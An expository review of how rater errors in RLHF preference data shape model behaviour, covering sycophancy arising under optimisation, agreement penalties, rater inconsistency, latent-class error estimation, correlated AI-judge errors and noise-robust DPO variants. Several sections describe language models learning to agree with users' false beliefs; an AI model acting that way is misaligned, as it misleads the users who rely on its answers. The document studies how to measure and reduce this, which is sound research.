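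Accurate labels can also cause sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset contains many valid claims, raters may be right to prefer agreement, but the model may still learn a general link between agreement and reward. For example, if users are right in 80% of the prompts and raters never make a mistake, the log-odds that the preferred answer agrees with the user are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A reward model that cannot distinguish true beliefs from false ones will give the same bonus for agreeing with either. Correcting the labels would not help, because they are already right. The developer would need a reward model that can recognise false claims, and more training examples that contain them.

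Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are part of the cause, people who label answers to their own prompts should favour agreement more than independent raters do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this happens, and that training on such users' labels produces more sycophantic models, but they have not tested either claim. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings and Chatbot Arena's votes both come from people judging answers to their own prompts.

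The evidence from the three datasets is mixed. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred response in Chatbot Arena was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by 23.4 percentage points. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judged responses as if they had written the requests. Over all claims, however, the gap was larger in HH-RLHF, at 10.6 points compared with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so a proper test would have prompt writers and independent raters judge answers to the same prompts. Each group would need to judge about 380 mixed pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 65% preference for agreement from a 55% one.

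### How optimisation changes behaviour

Let β be the optimisation strength, which is higher when RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting policy is weaker. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in the share of agreeing answers is

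change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

The covariance and the average are both computed over answers from the starting policy. Training increases agreement when the covariance is positive, which happens when e^(βr) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

Suppose agreeing answers are no better or worse on average, so the agreeing answer is better in half of the pairs. With the error rates from the earlier example of confident answers (Se = 0.9 and Sp = 0.6), raters choose it in 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65% of pairs. The learned reward gap is log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, whereas accurate labels would have given zero.

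If all agreeing answers have the same reward and all correcting answers have the same reward, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.62β):

| Optimisation strength β | Policy that starts at 50% agreement | Policy that starts at 5% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 65% | 9% |
| 5 | 96% | 54% |

At strength 1, the first policy agrees with the user exactly as often as the raters preferred agreement. At strength 5, it almost always agrees, although the reward model has not changed. Shapira and colleagues note that a policy already confident of the facts will change little, because it rarely writes agreeing answers for training to reinforce. The last column shows that strong optimisation can overcome this protection.

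When optimisation is weak, e^(βr) is approximately 1 + βr, so the sign of the average reward gap determines whether agreement rises. When optimisation is strong, the highest-scoring answers of each kind matter most. In the earlier example with a few very bad agreeing answers, the average gap was negative, and agreement falls when β is below about 0.1. At higher β, the policy mostly stops writing the bad answers, while the ordinary agreeing answers still score higher than the corrections. A policy that starts at 50% agreement reaches 57% at β = 1 and 87% at β = 5. The reverse can also happen if a few correcting answers have extremely high rewards. A developer should therefore look at the whole range of scores for each kind of answer, because the average gap reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

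Developers can also use a reward model without further training, through best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. A similar covariance formula applies, with each answer's rank in place of its reward. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly above every correcting one, a policy that starts at 50% agreement will return an agreeing answer 94% of the time when N is 4.

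### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement by adding pressure from the user to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the assistant's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate and correct the user if necessary. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

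The reward models gave correcting answers a higher average reward on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

Besides changing whether answers agreed with the user, the instructions may have made the supportive answers warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Some positive gaps may not be errors, because in one prompt template the user suggests the correct answer, and one published sample prompt asks for the assistant's favourite colour. The reward models are also small by current standards. The researchers did not measure B from human labels on these prompts, so only the mathematics supports the link between raters' errors and the reward gap.

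Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to test whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, then applied the sampling to a different language model's answers. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. Some of this was inevitable, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. But the gap was measured on answers that other models had been instructed to write, and it still predicted the direction of the change for answers written without those instructions. The policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

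Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the effect grew during training. They trained a small language model with an AI judge whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two versions rose from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

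### A penalty for agreement

A developer who cannot fix the labels can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max{ 0, (1/β)·log(m₁/m₀) }

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over the starting policy's agreeing and correcting answers. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, this penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary RLHF policy. It changes the balance between agreeing and correcting answers but leaves the relative probabilities within each group as they were. Calculating λ for every prompt would be expensive, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which prevents an increase on average.

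In the example with no true quality difference, λ is 0.62 and agreement stays at 50%. Accurate labels would also have kept agreement at 50%, but only because the true reward gap was zero. The table compares the results when the agreeing answer is better in 40% of pairs and the raters have the same error rates, for a policy that starts at 50% agreement, at optimisation strength 5.

| Reward | Reward gap | Agreement after training |
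|---|---|---|
| From the raters' labels | +0.41 | 88% |
| With the minimal penalty | 0 | 50% |
| From corrected labels | −0.41 | 12% |

The penalty stops sycophancy from increasing during training, but the policy keeps whatever sycophancy it had before. Corrected labels would train it to agree less. Correcting the labels requires good estimates of the raters' sensitivity and specificity, while the penalty requires a way to detect agreement with false beliefs.

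Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training, but related penalties have worked in other experiments. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a simple classifier to recognise sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity, then subtracted its score from the reward. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and used the reward to choose the best of up to 32 responses. Choosing with the ordinary reward made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, while choosing with the penalised reward made it depend less.

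OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses from the faster model were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. GPT-5's training differed from GPT-4o's in many other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the reward signal.

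Sycophancy is hard to detect because users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a neutral answer can resemble mild agreement. Penalising agreement also requires determining whether the user's belief is false, or the penalty will discourage agreement with users who are right. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) avoid judging the belief by having an AI grader compare the substance of a response with that of new responses to the same prompt without the user's opinion. They selected responses for fine-tuning using a reward that penalised differences in substance. The resulting models were much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics they had not been trained on.

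Even a fairly accurate detector can fail under strong optimisation. The example with a reward gap of 0.62 shows this if the detector always misses the same 10% of agreeing answers but never flags a correcting one. With λ = 0.62, agreement rises from 50% to only 52% at strength 1, but to 76% at strength 5. The missed answers still earn the full reward for agreement, so at strength 5 they grow from 5% of the policy's output to 54%. A larger penalty cannot solve this problem, because even if it eliminated every agreeing answer the detector recognises, 69% of the remaining answers would agree with the user. The developer would have to check samples of the trained policy's answers by hand and retrain the detector on the agreement it missed.

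## Inconsistent raters and questions without a correct answer

A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs works only if the developer can tell which beliefs are false. For many of the questions that raters judge, nobody can, because the answer depends on taste or values. Some raters also have no settled opinion on these questions and answer differently when asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that developers should check for this inconsistency before deciding how to combine raters' choices.

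Survey researchers have known about this problem since 1964, when Converse found that many people's answers to policy questions barely correlated with their answers to the same questions months later. He called an answer from someone without an opinion a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from preferences constructed on the spot from whatever catches people's attention, and from measurement artifacts such as misreading the task. They count only the remaining answers as genuine preferences.

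### Do raters agree with themselves?

The researchers looked for inconsistency in two datasets. In the first, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people from many countries scored chatbot responses. They received no guidelines on what makes a response good, because the purpose was to record different views. In the second, described in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people used their own values to score the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

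In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, mostly on greetings and simple facts, and 14 as constructed preferences. These cases came from a search for inconsistency, so they don't show how common it is. Among near-duplicate pairs, 20% had a gap of at least 15 points in the main analysis, and 55% did in a robustness check with a far larger pool of pairs. The rate evidently depends on which pairs count as duplicates.

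PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. However, only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the raters' average scores for these two prompts also differed, at 80 for the first and 65 for the second. The first prompt may be worse, or its wording may have swayed most raters in the same direction.

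### Filtering out inconsistent raters

To study what inconsistency does to the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues gave every PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm and privacy. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, the ratio is

variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance in random sets of the same rater's scores

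A ratio near 1 means the scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random. The researchers read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

The more consistent half of raters, those with below-median ratios, scored prompts 13 points higher on average than the other half. A rater's ratio correlated with their average score at −0.65. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.5 points.

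The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its score was above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In their detailed results, 17 of 150 labels flip when only the more consistent raters vote, and 11 flip when only the less consistent ones do. These add up to 28 flips, or 18.7%, so the reported 18.6% seems to count both. A developer who kept only the more consistent raters would flip 11% of the labels. Some of those flips may be due to chance, since using a random half of the raters would also flip a few.

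The ratio does not measure whether raters repeat their own judgements, so the filter may not remove errors. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected mostly borderline ones. A theme can therefore contain both mild and severe prompts, which a careful rater should score differently.

Suppose there are two themes, child harm and privacy, each with five prompts that range from mild to severe. One rater scores the prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in both themes, so the ratio of within-theme variance to overall variance is about 1. A second rater scores everything about child harm near 90 and everything about privacy near 20, so the ratio is close to 0. The filter would keep the second rater and drop the first, although the first paid more attention to the individual prompts. The second may sincerely believe that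 some topics are off limits. If people with that belief also tend to score more harshly, the filter removes raters with a more lenient view of harm along with any careless ones.

The paper also found that raters' demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted their ratios, so the filter would probably not single out a demographic group. But in a statistical model of the ratios, differences between raters accounted for only about 11% of the variance, compared with about half for differences between themes, which makes the ratio a poor basis for excluding people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

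Repeating some items tests consistency more directly. The researchers suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Twenty repeats will usually distinguish a rater who makes the same choice 90% of the time from one who answers at random, but not from one who makes the same choice 75% of the time. A perfectly consistent rater can still give wrong labels, for example by always picking the longer answer.

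### What a wrong label can mean

When a rater contradicts an earlier choice, at least one of the two choices doesn't reflect a stable preference, but raters may disagree with each other without any of them making a mistake. Every correction described so far assumes a true label, and critics object that many comparisons don't have one. The objection holds for only some labels, depending on what the developer wants the label to record.

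| What the label should record | True label | What makes a label wrong | Possible reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable correctness | The response that is correct | The rater chose the incorrect one | An answer key or program tests |
| Considered expert judgement | The response that qualified people would prefer, given time and evidence | The rater's choice departs from that judgement | Several experts' verdicts |
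| The rater's own preference | The response this rater would choose on reflection | The rater hurried, misread or followed a cue they would reject | The same rater's later, more careful choice |
| Values on which people differ | None for the pair, but one for each person | The label misreports that person's view | That person's considered view |

The true label is easiest to define when raters judge correctness, because it does not depend on anyone's opinion. Expert judgement is similar when experts mostly agree. If seven of ten doctors prefer one piece of advice and three prefer the other, the developer can adopt the majority view as the standard, but that does not make the other three wrong.

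When a label records a rater's own preference, the reference label has to come from the same rater. That reference label may also be unstable, since people in Wu's experiment often justified a response they had rejected. Asking raters to reflect may create a preference they didn't have before.

Some apparent disagreements about values come from ambiguous wording in the question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so repeating items won't reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters or testing whether items work differently across groups, and then fixing the instructions. A developer who instead trained a separate reward model for each rater would be mistaking different readings of a word for different values.

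Pluralists hold that much of the remaining disagreement is information that a developer should keep. In support of this view, Li and colleagues found that raters' backgrounds predict their scores. People who had experienced more online toxicity judged prompts more harmful, while men, liberals and more educated people judged them less harmful. These and other traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in scores, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. But people with the same background can have different values, so the unexplained variance is not all error. AI safety models also predicted raters' scores better when tailored to individual raters, which would not happen if raters differed only by random noise.

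Correction is still useful here if it aims to recover the view each person would hold on reflection. Suppose that 30% of the public would, on reflection, call a request harmful. In a hurried survey, 80% of those people call it harmful, and so do 20% of everyone else. The survey records 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%. Given the correct error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true 30%. A method that assumes one true answer per request would treat all 38% who answered "harmful" as mistaken.

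The developer must then decide how to treat the 30% of raters in the minority. A standard reward model converts the 70/30 split into a single score difference, and a strongly optimised policy will nearly always produce the response that most raters prefer. Estimating error rates more accurately cannot determine whether that is fair.

### Estimating error rates without reference labels

When a true label exists but nobody has recorded it, repeated ratings can sometimes substitute for reference labels. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) set out to estimate how often individual observers make errors in patients' records when the true response is unavailable. Their latent class model treats the truth as an unobserved category. According to the documentation for the statistical software Stan, the model contains each item's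 true category, the share of items in each category, and each rater's probability of giving each answer when the item belongs to a given category. For a yes-or-no label, those probabilities give the rater's sensitivity and specificity.

The calculation can start by treating majority votes as provisionally correct and estimating each rater's error rates against them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each possible label is the true one, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. It uses only the ratings, whereas some other methods infer flipped labels from features of the responses.

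The key assumption is that raters err independently, given the truth. If a response is worse, one rater's mistake about it must not make another rater's mistake more likely. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, used this assumption to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests. Both tests are applied to the same people in two populations where the disease is not equally common, and each test must have the same error rates in both populations. Each population provides three independent numbers, because the shares of people with each of the four combinations of results must add up to one. The resulting six numbers are just enough to estimate six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

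Hui and Walter applied the model to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and Tine tests, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, respectively. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests are much more alike. The culture results also checked only the estimated rates of missed cases, not those of false positives.

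For preference labels, the two tests could be a crowdworker and an AI judge, and the two populations could be two sets of prompts. The developer would have to assume that a persuasive wrong answer that fools the crowdworker is no more likely than other wrong answers to fool the judge. Each rater's error rates would also have to be the same for both sets of prompts, which rules out much of the differential error described in earlier sections.

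The equations also have a second solution that fits the data equally well. It swaps "diseased" and "healthy" throughout, which makes accurate tests appear inaccurate. To choose between them, Hui and Walter assume that the standard test is better than chance. This is sensible for a medical test in regular use, but raters may do no better than chance on the pairs where a correction matters most.

### When raters share a bias

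Suppose that on a certain kind of pair, each of three raters errs 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when all three err or exactly two do:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.65

The majority vote is wrong more often than a single rater, and with 25 raters it is wrong 85% of the time. A large panel improved accuracy in the earlier example of confident answers, but here the same arithmetic lowers it. A latent class model fitted to these pairs, with the usual assumption that raters beat chance, would estimate that raters are right 60% of the time and would tend to label the wrong answer as correct.

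The agreement rate between raters can't show whether they are usually right or usually wrong. Two independent raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), and so do two who are each wrong 90% of the time.

Mixing such pairs with ordinary ones makes the problem even harder to detect. Suppose raters err on 10% of ordinary pairs, which make up 80% of a dataset, and on 60% of the rest. Their true error rate is 20%, and two raters agree on 76% of pairs. A developer who assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair would estimate from this agreement that the error rate is only 14%. The estimate is too low because the raters tend to be wrong about the same pairs.

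This effect can be large in AI judges. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. All seven models judged 250 items ten times under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 52,500 judgements. People had already labelled the items, so the researchers could check their estimates against those labels.

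If any two judgements of the same item have a correlation of ρ, given the truth, then N judgements carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the 150 items in the easier set, which was about half right and half wrong, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten judgements were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More repetition hardly helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.71, that limit is 1.4.

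A standard latent class model handles such data badly because it assumes that a judge's errors are independent. Independent errors are very unlikely to make a judge accept the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, so the fitted model classifies that answer as right and the judge as nearly perfect. In all 42 combinations of judge, instructions and question set, the model underestimated the total error rate (the share of wrong answers accepted plus the share of right answers rejected). Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted never contained the value calculated from the human labels.

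Zhang and Martinez replace the standard model's binomial distribution with a beta-binomial one. Each item gets its own chance of acceptance, drawn from a distribution whose average depends on whether the answer is right. Some wrong answers can then have a very high chance of acceptance, so a run of ten identical mistakes is less surprising. This adds one unknown, ρ, and raises the number of judgements needed per item from three to at least five.

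On the easier set, the new model's 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted contained the human-label value in 19 of 21 settings, but they were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 for the standard model. Much of the improvement thus comes from wider intervals, which reflect how little can be learned from the repeated judgements. In simulations with a correlation of 0.75 and ten judgements per item, the new model still estimated the total error rate at about 0.15 when the true rate was 0.25.

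The second solution also occurred in practice. In seven settings, all with harder questions and no reference answer, the judges performed at or below chance. The beta-binomial model, which assumes that judges do better than chance, then ranked wrong answers above right ones. Giving it human labels for 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 27 percentage points to 4. The researchers had chosen the labelled items to match the true proportions of right and wrong answers, so a random sample would help somewhat less. Even with the labels, the model was still not good at identifying which of the unlabelled answers were right.

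For human raters, the same calculation requires several people to judge each pair, but many preference datasets record only one choice per pair. Even with several judgments, the developer needs evidence from outside the rater pool to know whether a strong consensus is correct.

### The rater-state hypothesis

Working conditions could also give raters a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people who label under sustained stress, or after long exposure to distressing material, may start to favour responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally. They offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The reports of strain they cite mostly concern content moderators, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses.

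In their model, if strain raises the chance of choosing the validating response by δ, and a share f of the labels comes from strained raters, the overall rate of choosing it rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, both invented for illustration, a rate of 50% becomes 53%. The learned reward difference is log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. If every validating response received this extra reward, a policy that started at 50% validating responses would reach 65% at optimisation strength 5.

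Averaging does not remove this shift, or any other persistent shift in one direction. Correlation between raters is a separate problem, which makes the estimate less precise but leaves the expected shift at 3 points. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. Testing the reward model on more labels from the same workforce would not reveal the shift, because those labels contain it too.

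Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing material. The most direct test requires records of who labelled what, when, and after how much exposure, which companies usually keep private. If raters' choices stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

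They also outline a pilot study that outsiders could run on three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. The study would use 200 prompts to test whether measures such as how early a response validates the user are reliable, and whether they differ between distressing and neutral topics. A positive result would not show that strained raters caused the pattern, because the developer may want a warm model or may have used training data that already had that style.

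A company could run a cheaper first check by having raters judge some of the same pairs at the start and end of a shift. Ordinary inconsistency should change their choices about equally in both directions, while the proposed kind of strain should move them towards the validating response. Randomising which pairs come first would help separate the effect of strain from the effect of seeing a pair a second time.

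## Estimating flipped labels from the labels alone

Many preference datasets contain one choice per pair and no reference labels, so a developer cannot compare raters with experts or with one another. Several methods try to estimate which labels are wrong from the dataset itself. Most assume that the rater judges correctly but the recorded label then flips with some probability. They identify such flips well when researchers add them to a dataset, but they cannot distinguish a bias shared by most raters from a real preference.

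### Losses that assume uniform flips

Many of these methods modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. RLHF's ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β the optimisation strength. DPO applies this relationship in reverse. It looks at how far the policy has raised or lowered an answer's probability and works out which reward would have produced that change:

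implied reward = (1/β)·log( policy's probability of the answer / its starting probability )

This leaves out a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. Let p be σ(implied reward of the chosen response − implied reward of the rejected one), the probability the policy assigns to the label being right. The DPO loss is −log p, the usual Bradley–Terry loss, so wrong labels distort the implied rewards just as they would a reward model.

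*Provably Robust DPO*, a method for random flips, assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) replaces the loss with one that is correct on average over the flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it out in a form equivalent to

[ −(1 − ε)·log p + ε·log(1 − p) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The second term subtracts the contribution of flipped labels. At ε = 0.5 the divisor is zero, because the labels are then pure noise. An older method, label smoothing, adds that term instead of subtracting it and does not divide:

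−(1 − ε)·log p − ε·log(1 − p)

The robust loss and label smoothing move the learned preference in opposite directions. If raters choose the longer response in 60% of pairs and ε is 0.1, the robust loss raises the learned share to (0.6 − 0.1)/0.8 = 62.5%, the same value the Rogan–Gladen formula gives. Label smoothing lowers it to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. When ε is below 0.5, neither loss can move a share across 50%, so they can't correct a preference that directional error has reversed.

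### A flip probability for each pair

Raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give each pair its own ε. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, minimises

−log[ (1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p) ]

The first term inside the brackets covers the case where the chosen response is better and the label is correct, and the second covers the case where the chosen response is worse and the label was flipped. This is the corrected reward-model loss from the drug trial discussion, with sensitivity and specificity both set to 1 − ε.

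A logistic regression gives the flip probability, ε = σ(ω₀ + ω·h), where h holds six features of the pair. These are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities under the policy, and implied rewards. The log-probabilities are used to capture perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. The idea is that raters err more on long or hard-to-read responses, and that the margin between the implied rewards shows how easily the policy can tell the two responses apart.

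Training updates the flip model on some batches and the policy on others. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, so Xu and colleagues add a warm-up that uses the policy's early predictions to fit the flip model. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 77% to 85% without the warm-up and 97% to 99% with it.

The warm-up matters because each model depends on the other being roughly right. Xu and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the same policy as clean labels would, given the correct ε. They also prove that the flip model converges to the correct parameters, given the correct p. Neither proof covers learning both models at once.

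The effect on training is easiest to see in the gradient weight, which is how hard a label pushes the two responses' implied rewards apart. In ordinary DPO the weight is 1 − p. In the flipping-aware version it is

(1 − p) · (1 − 2ε)·p / [ (1 − 2ε)·p + ε ]

The table shows the weights for a label that the policy finds implausible, uncertain or plausible.

| p | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | Flipping-aware, ε = 0.2 | Flipping-aware, ε = 0.8 |
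|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 | −0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 | −0.21 |

Robust DPO gives the most weight to implausible labels. This is correct on average, because correctly labelled pairs get the same extra weight, but a single wrong label can do a lot of damage. Flipping-aware DPO gives an implausible label little weight if there is even a modest probability, ε, that it was flipped. When ε is 0.5 the weight is zero, and above 0.5 it is negative, so training pushes towards the response the rater rejected.

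### Recovering planted flips

Xu and colleagues tested the method by flipping labels in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden. They used a randomly initialised logistic model of the same kind of features to assign each pair a flip probability. They tuned this model so that a set share of pairs, from 10% to 40%, had a probability of at least 0.8, and then flipped those pairs. The learned flip model was given only the length features, so it could not reproduce the planted process exactly. The table gives the accuracy of a small model, Pythia-1B, on test pairs without planted flips.

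| Method | UltraFeedback, no flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | HH_Golden, no flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 82.5% | 60.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 96.8% | 87.8% | 56.8% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

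The method lost almost no accuracy even with 40% of labels flipped, and larger models gave similar results. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B reached 79% with flipping-aware DPO and 65% with ordinary DPO.

However, the planted errors were unusually easy to find. Every label in one region of the feature space was wrong, and the rest of the data was unchanged. If a policy learns what good answers look like from the unchanged pairs, its predictions will conflict with the labels in that region. Real raters seldom mislabel every pair of a certain length.

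Only the results without planted flips show how the method handles errors already in the data. On UltraFeedback, the method's accuracy was about 5 points higher than ordinary DPO's, but with either method an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's about 67% of the time. The test labels also come from the same dataset as the training labels, so higher accuracy does not show that the method removed a bias they share.

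### Errors that favour the longer answer

All six features stay the same if we swap the two responses. The flip probability can rise when one response is much longer than the other, but it is the same whether the rater chose the longer response or the shorter one. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore equal among pairs with identical features.

Directional error does not fit this model. In the earlier example, where raters' errors turned a true share of 0.4 into an observed share of 0.6, the flip probability would have to satisfy

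(1 − ε)·0.4 + ε·0.6 = 0.6

which gives ε = 1. Raters would have to be wrong about every pair, when in fact they were right about 72%. If their specificity fell from 0.6 to 0.4, they would choose the confident response in 72% of pairs, and no value of ε could reproduce that. Starting from a true share of 0.4, flips can only produce shares between 0.4 and 0.6.

Errors that don't depend on which response is which can still do harm, and a flip model might help with these. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard because the responses are about equally good from pairs that are hard because raters don't notice a large difference. Suppose A is the best of three answers to a prompt, but few raters notice its advantage because it is subtle. In 100 comparisons of each pair, raters prefer A to B 52 times, A to C 55 times and B to C 75 times. The majority is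 right about every pair, but the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score because B wins 123 comparisons in total and A wins only 107.

A flip model could rank A first if it were given the information that raters often miss A's advantage, but the labels do not contain that information. If raters choose one response 60% of the time, the true probability could be 0.6 with no flips, 0.7 with ε = 0.25, or 0.9 with ε = 0.375. Flipping-aware DPO chooses between these explanations by assuming that ε depends on the method's six features and that what the policy has learned from other pairs applies to this one.

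### A bias that looks like a reward

Adding a feature for which response is longer would let the flip model represent directional error, but the labels still could not show how large that error is. Suppose raters give a bonus b for each unit of a cue, and c is the amount of the cue in a response. The log-odds that they choose response 1 over response 2 are

r(1) − r(2) + b·[ c(1) − c(2) ] = [ r(1) + b·c(1) ] − [ r(2) + b·c(2) ]

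The right-hand side is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model in which each response has the reward r + b·c. A rater's bonus for the cue and a real reward for the cue therefore give the same choice probabilities in every pair. Xing proves this for any tendency that can be written as a difference between two scores, and shows more generally that comparisons alone cannot separate reward, attention and default tendencies.

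For example, suppose the log-odds in favour of confident responses are +0.4. Confidence could raise the true reward by 0.4, with unbiased raters. It could also have no effect on the true reward, with raters giving confident responses a bonus of 0.4, or it could lower the true reward by 0.4, with a bonus of 0.8. The first case needs no correction, while in the last, the correction reverses the sign of the learned reward for confidence.

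If 10% of labels flip at random, raters will choose even an overwhelmingly better response only 90% of the time, whereas the Bradley–Terry model allows the rate to approach 100%. A developer could estimate the flip rate, ε, from that ceiling, but this relies on the Bradley–Terry curve describing raters' choices exactly. A bias that acts as a bonus doesn't create such a ceiling.

The developer needs information beyond the ordinary labels to separate bias from reward. Reference labels provide it directly. An experiment can also help. For example, the developer could rewrite an answer in a more confident tone without changing its content, then have raters compare each version with the same rival answer. The difference between the two versions' log-odds of being preferred is the effect of tone, which counts as bias if the developer has decided that tone should not matter.

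Another option is to change the conditions under which raters work. If their preference for confident answers shrinks when they get more time or the source text, inattention probably explains part of it. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that response times contained information about the size of a difference that was missing from single choices.

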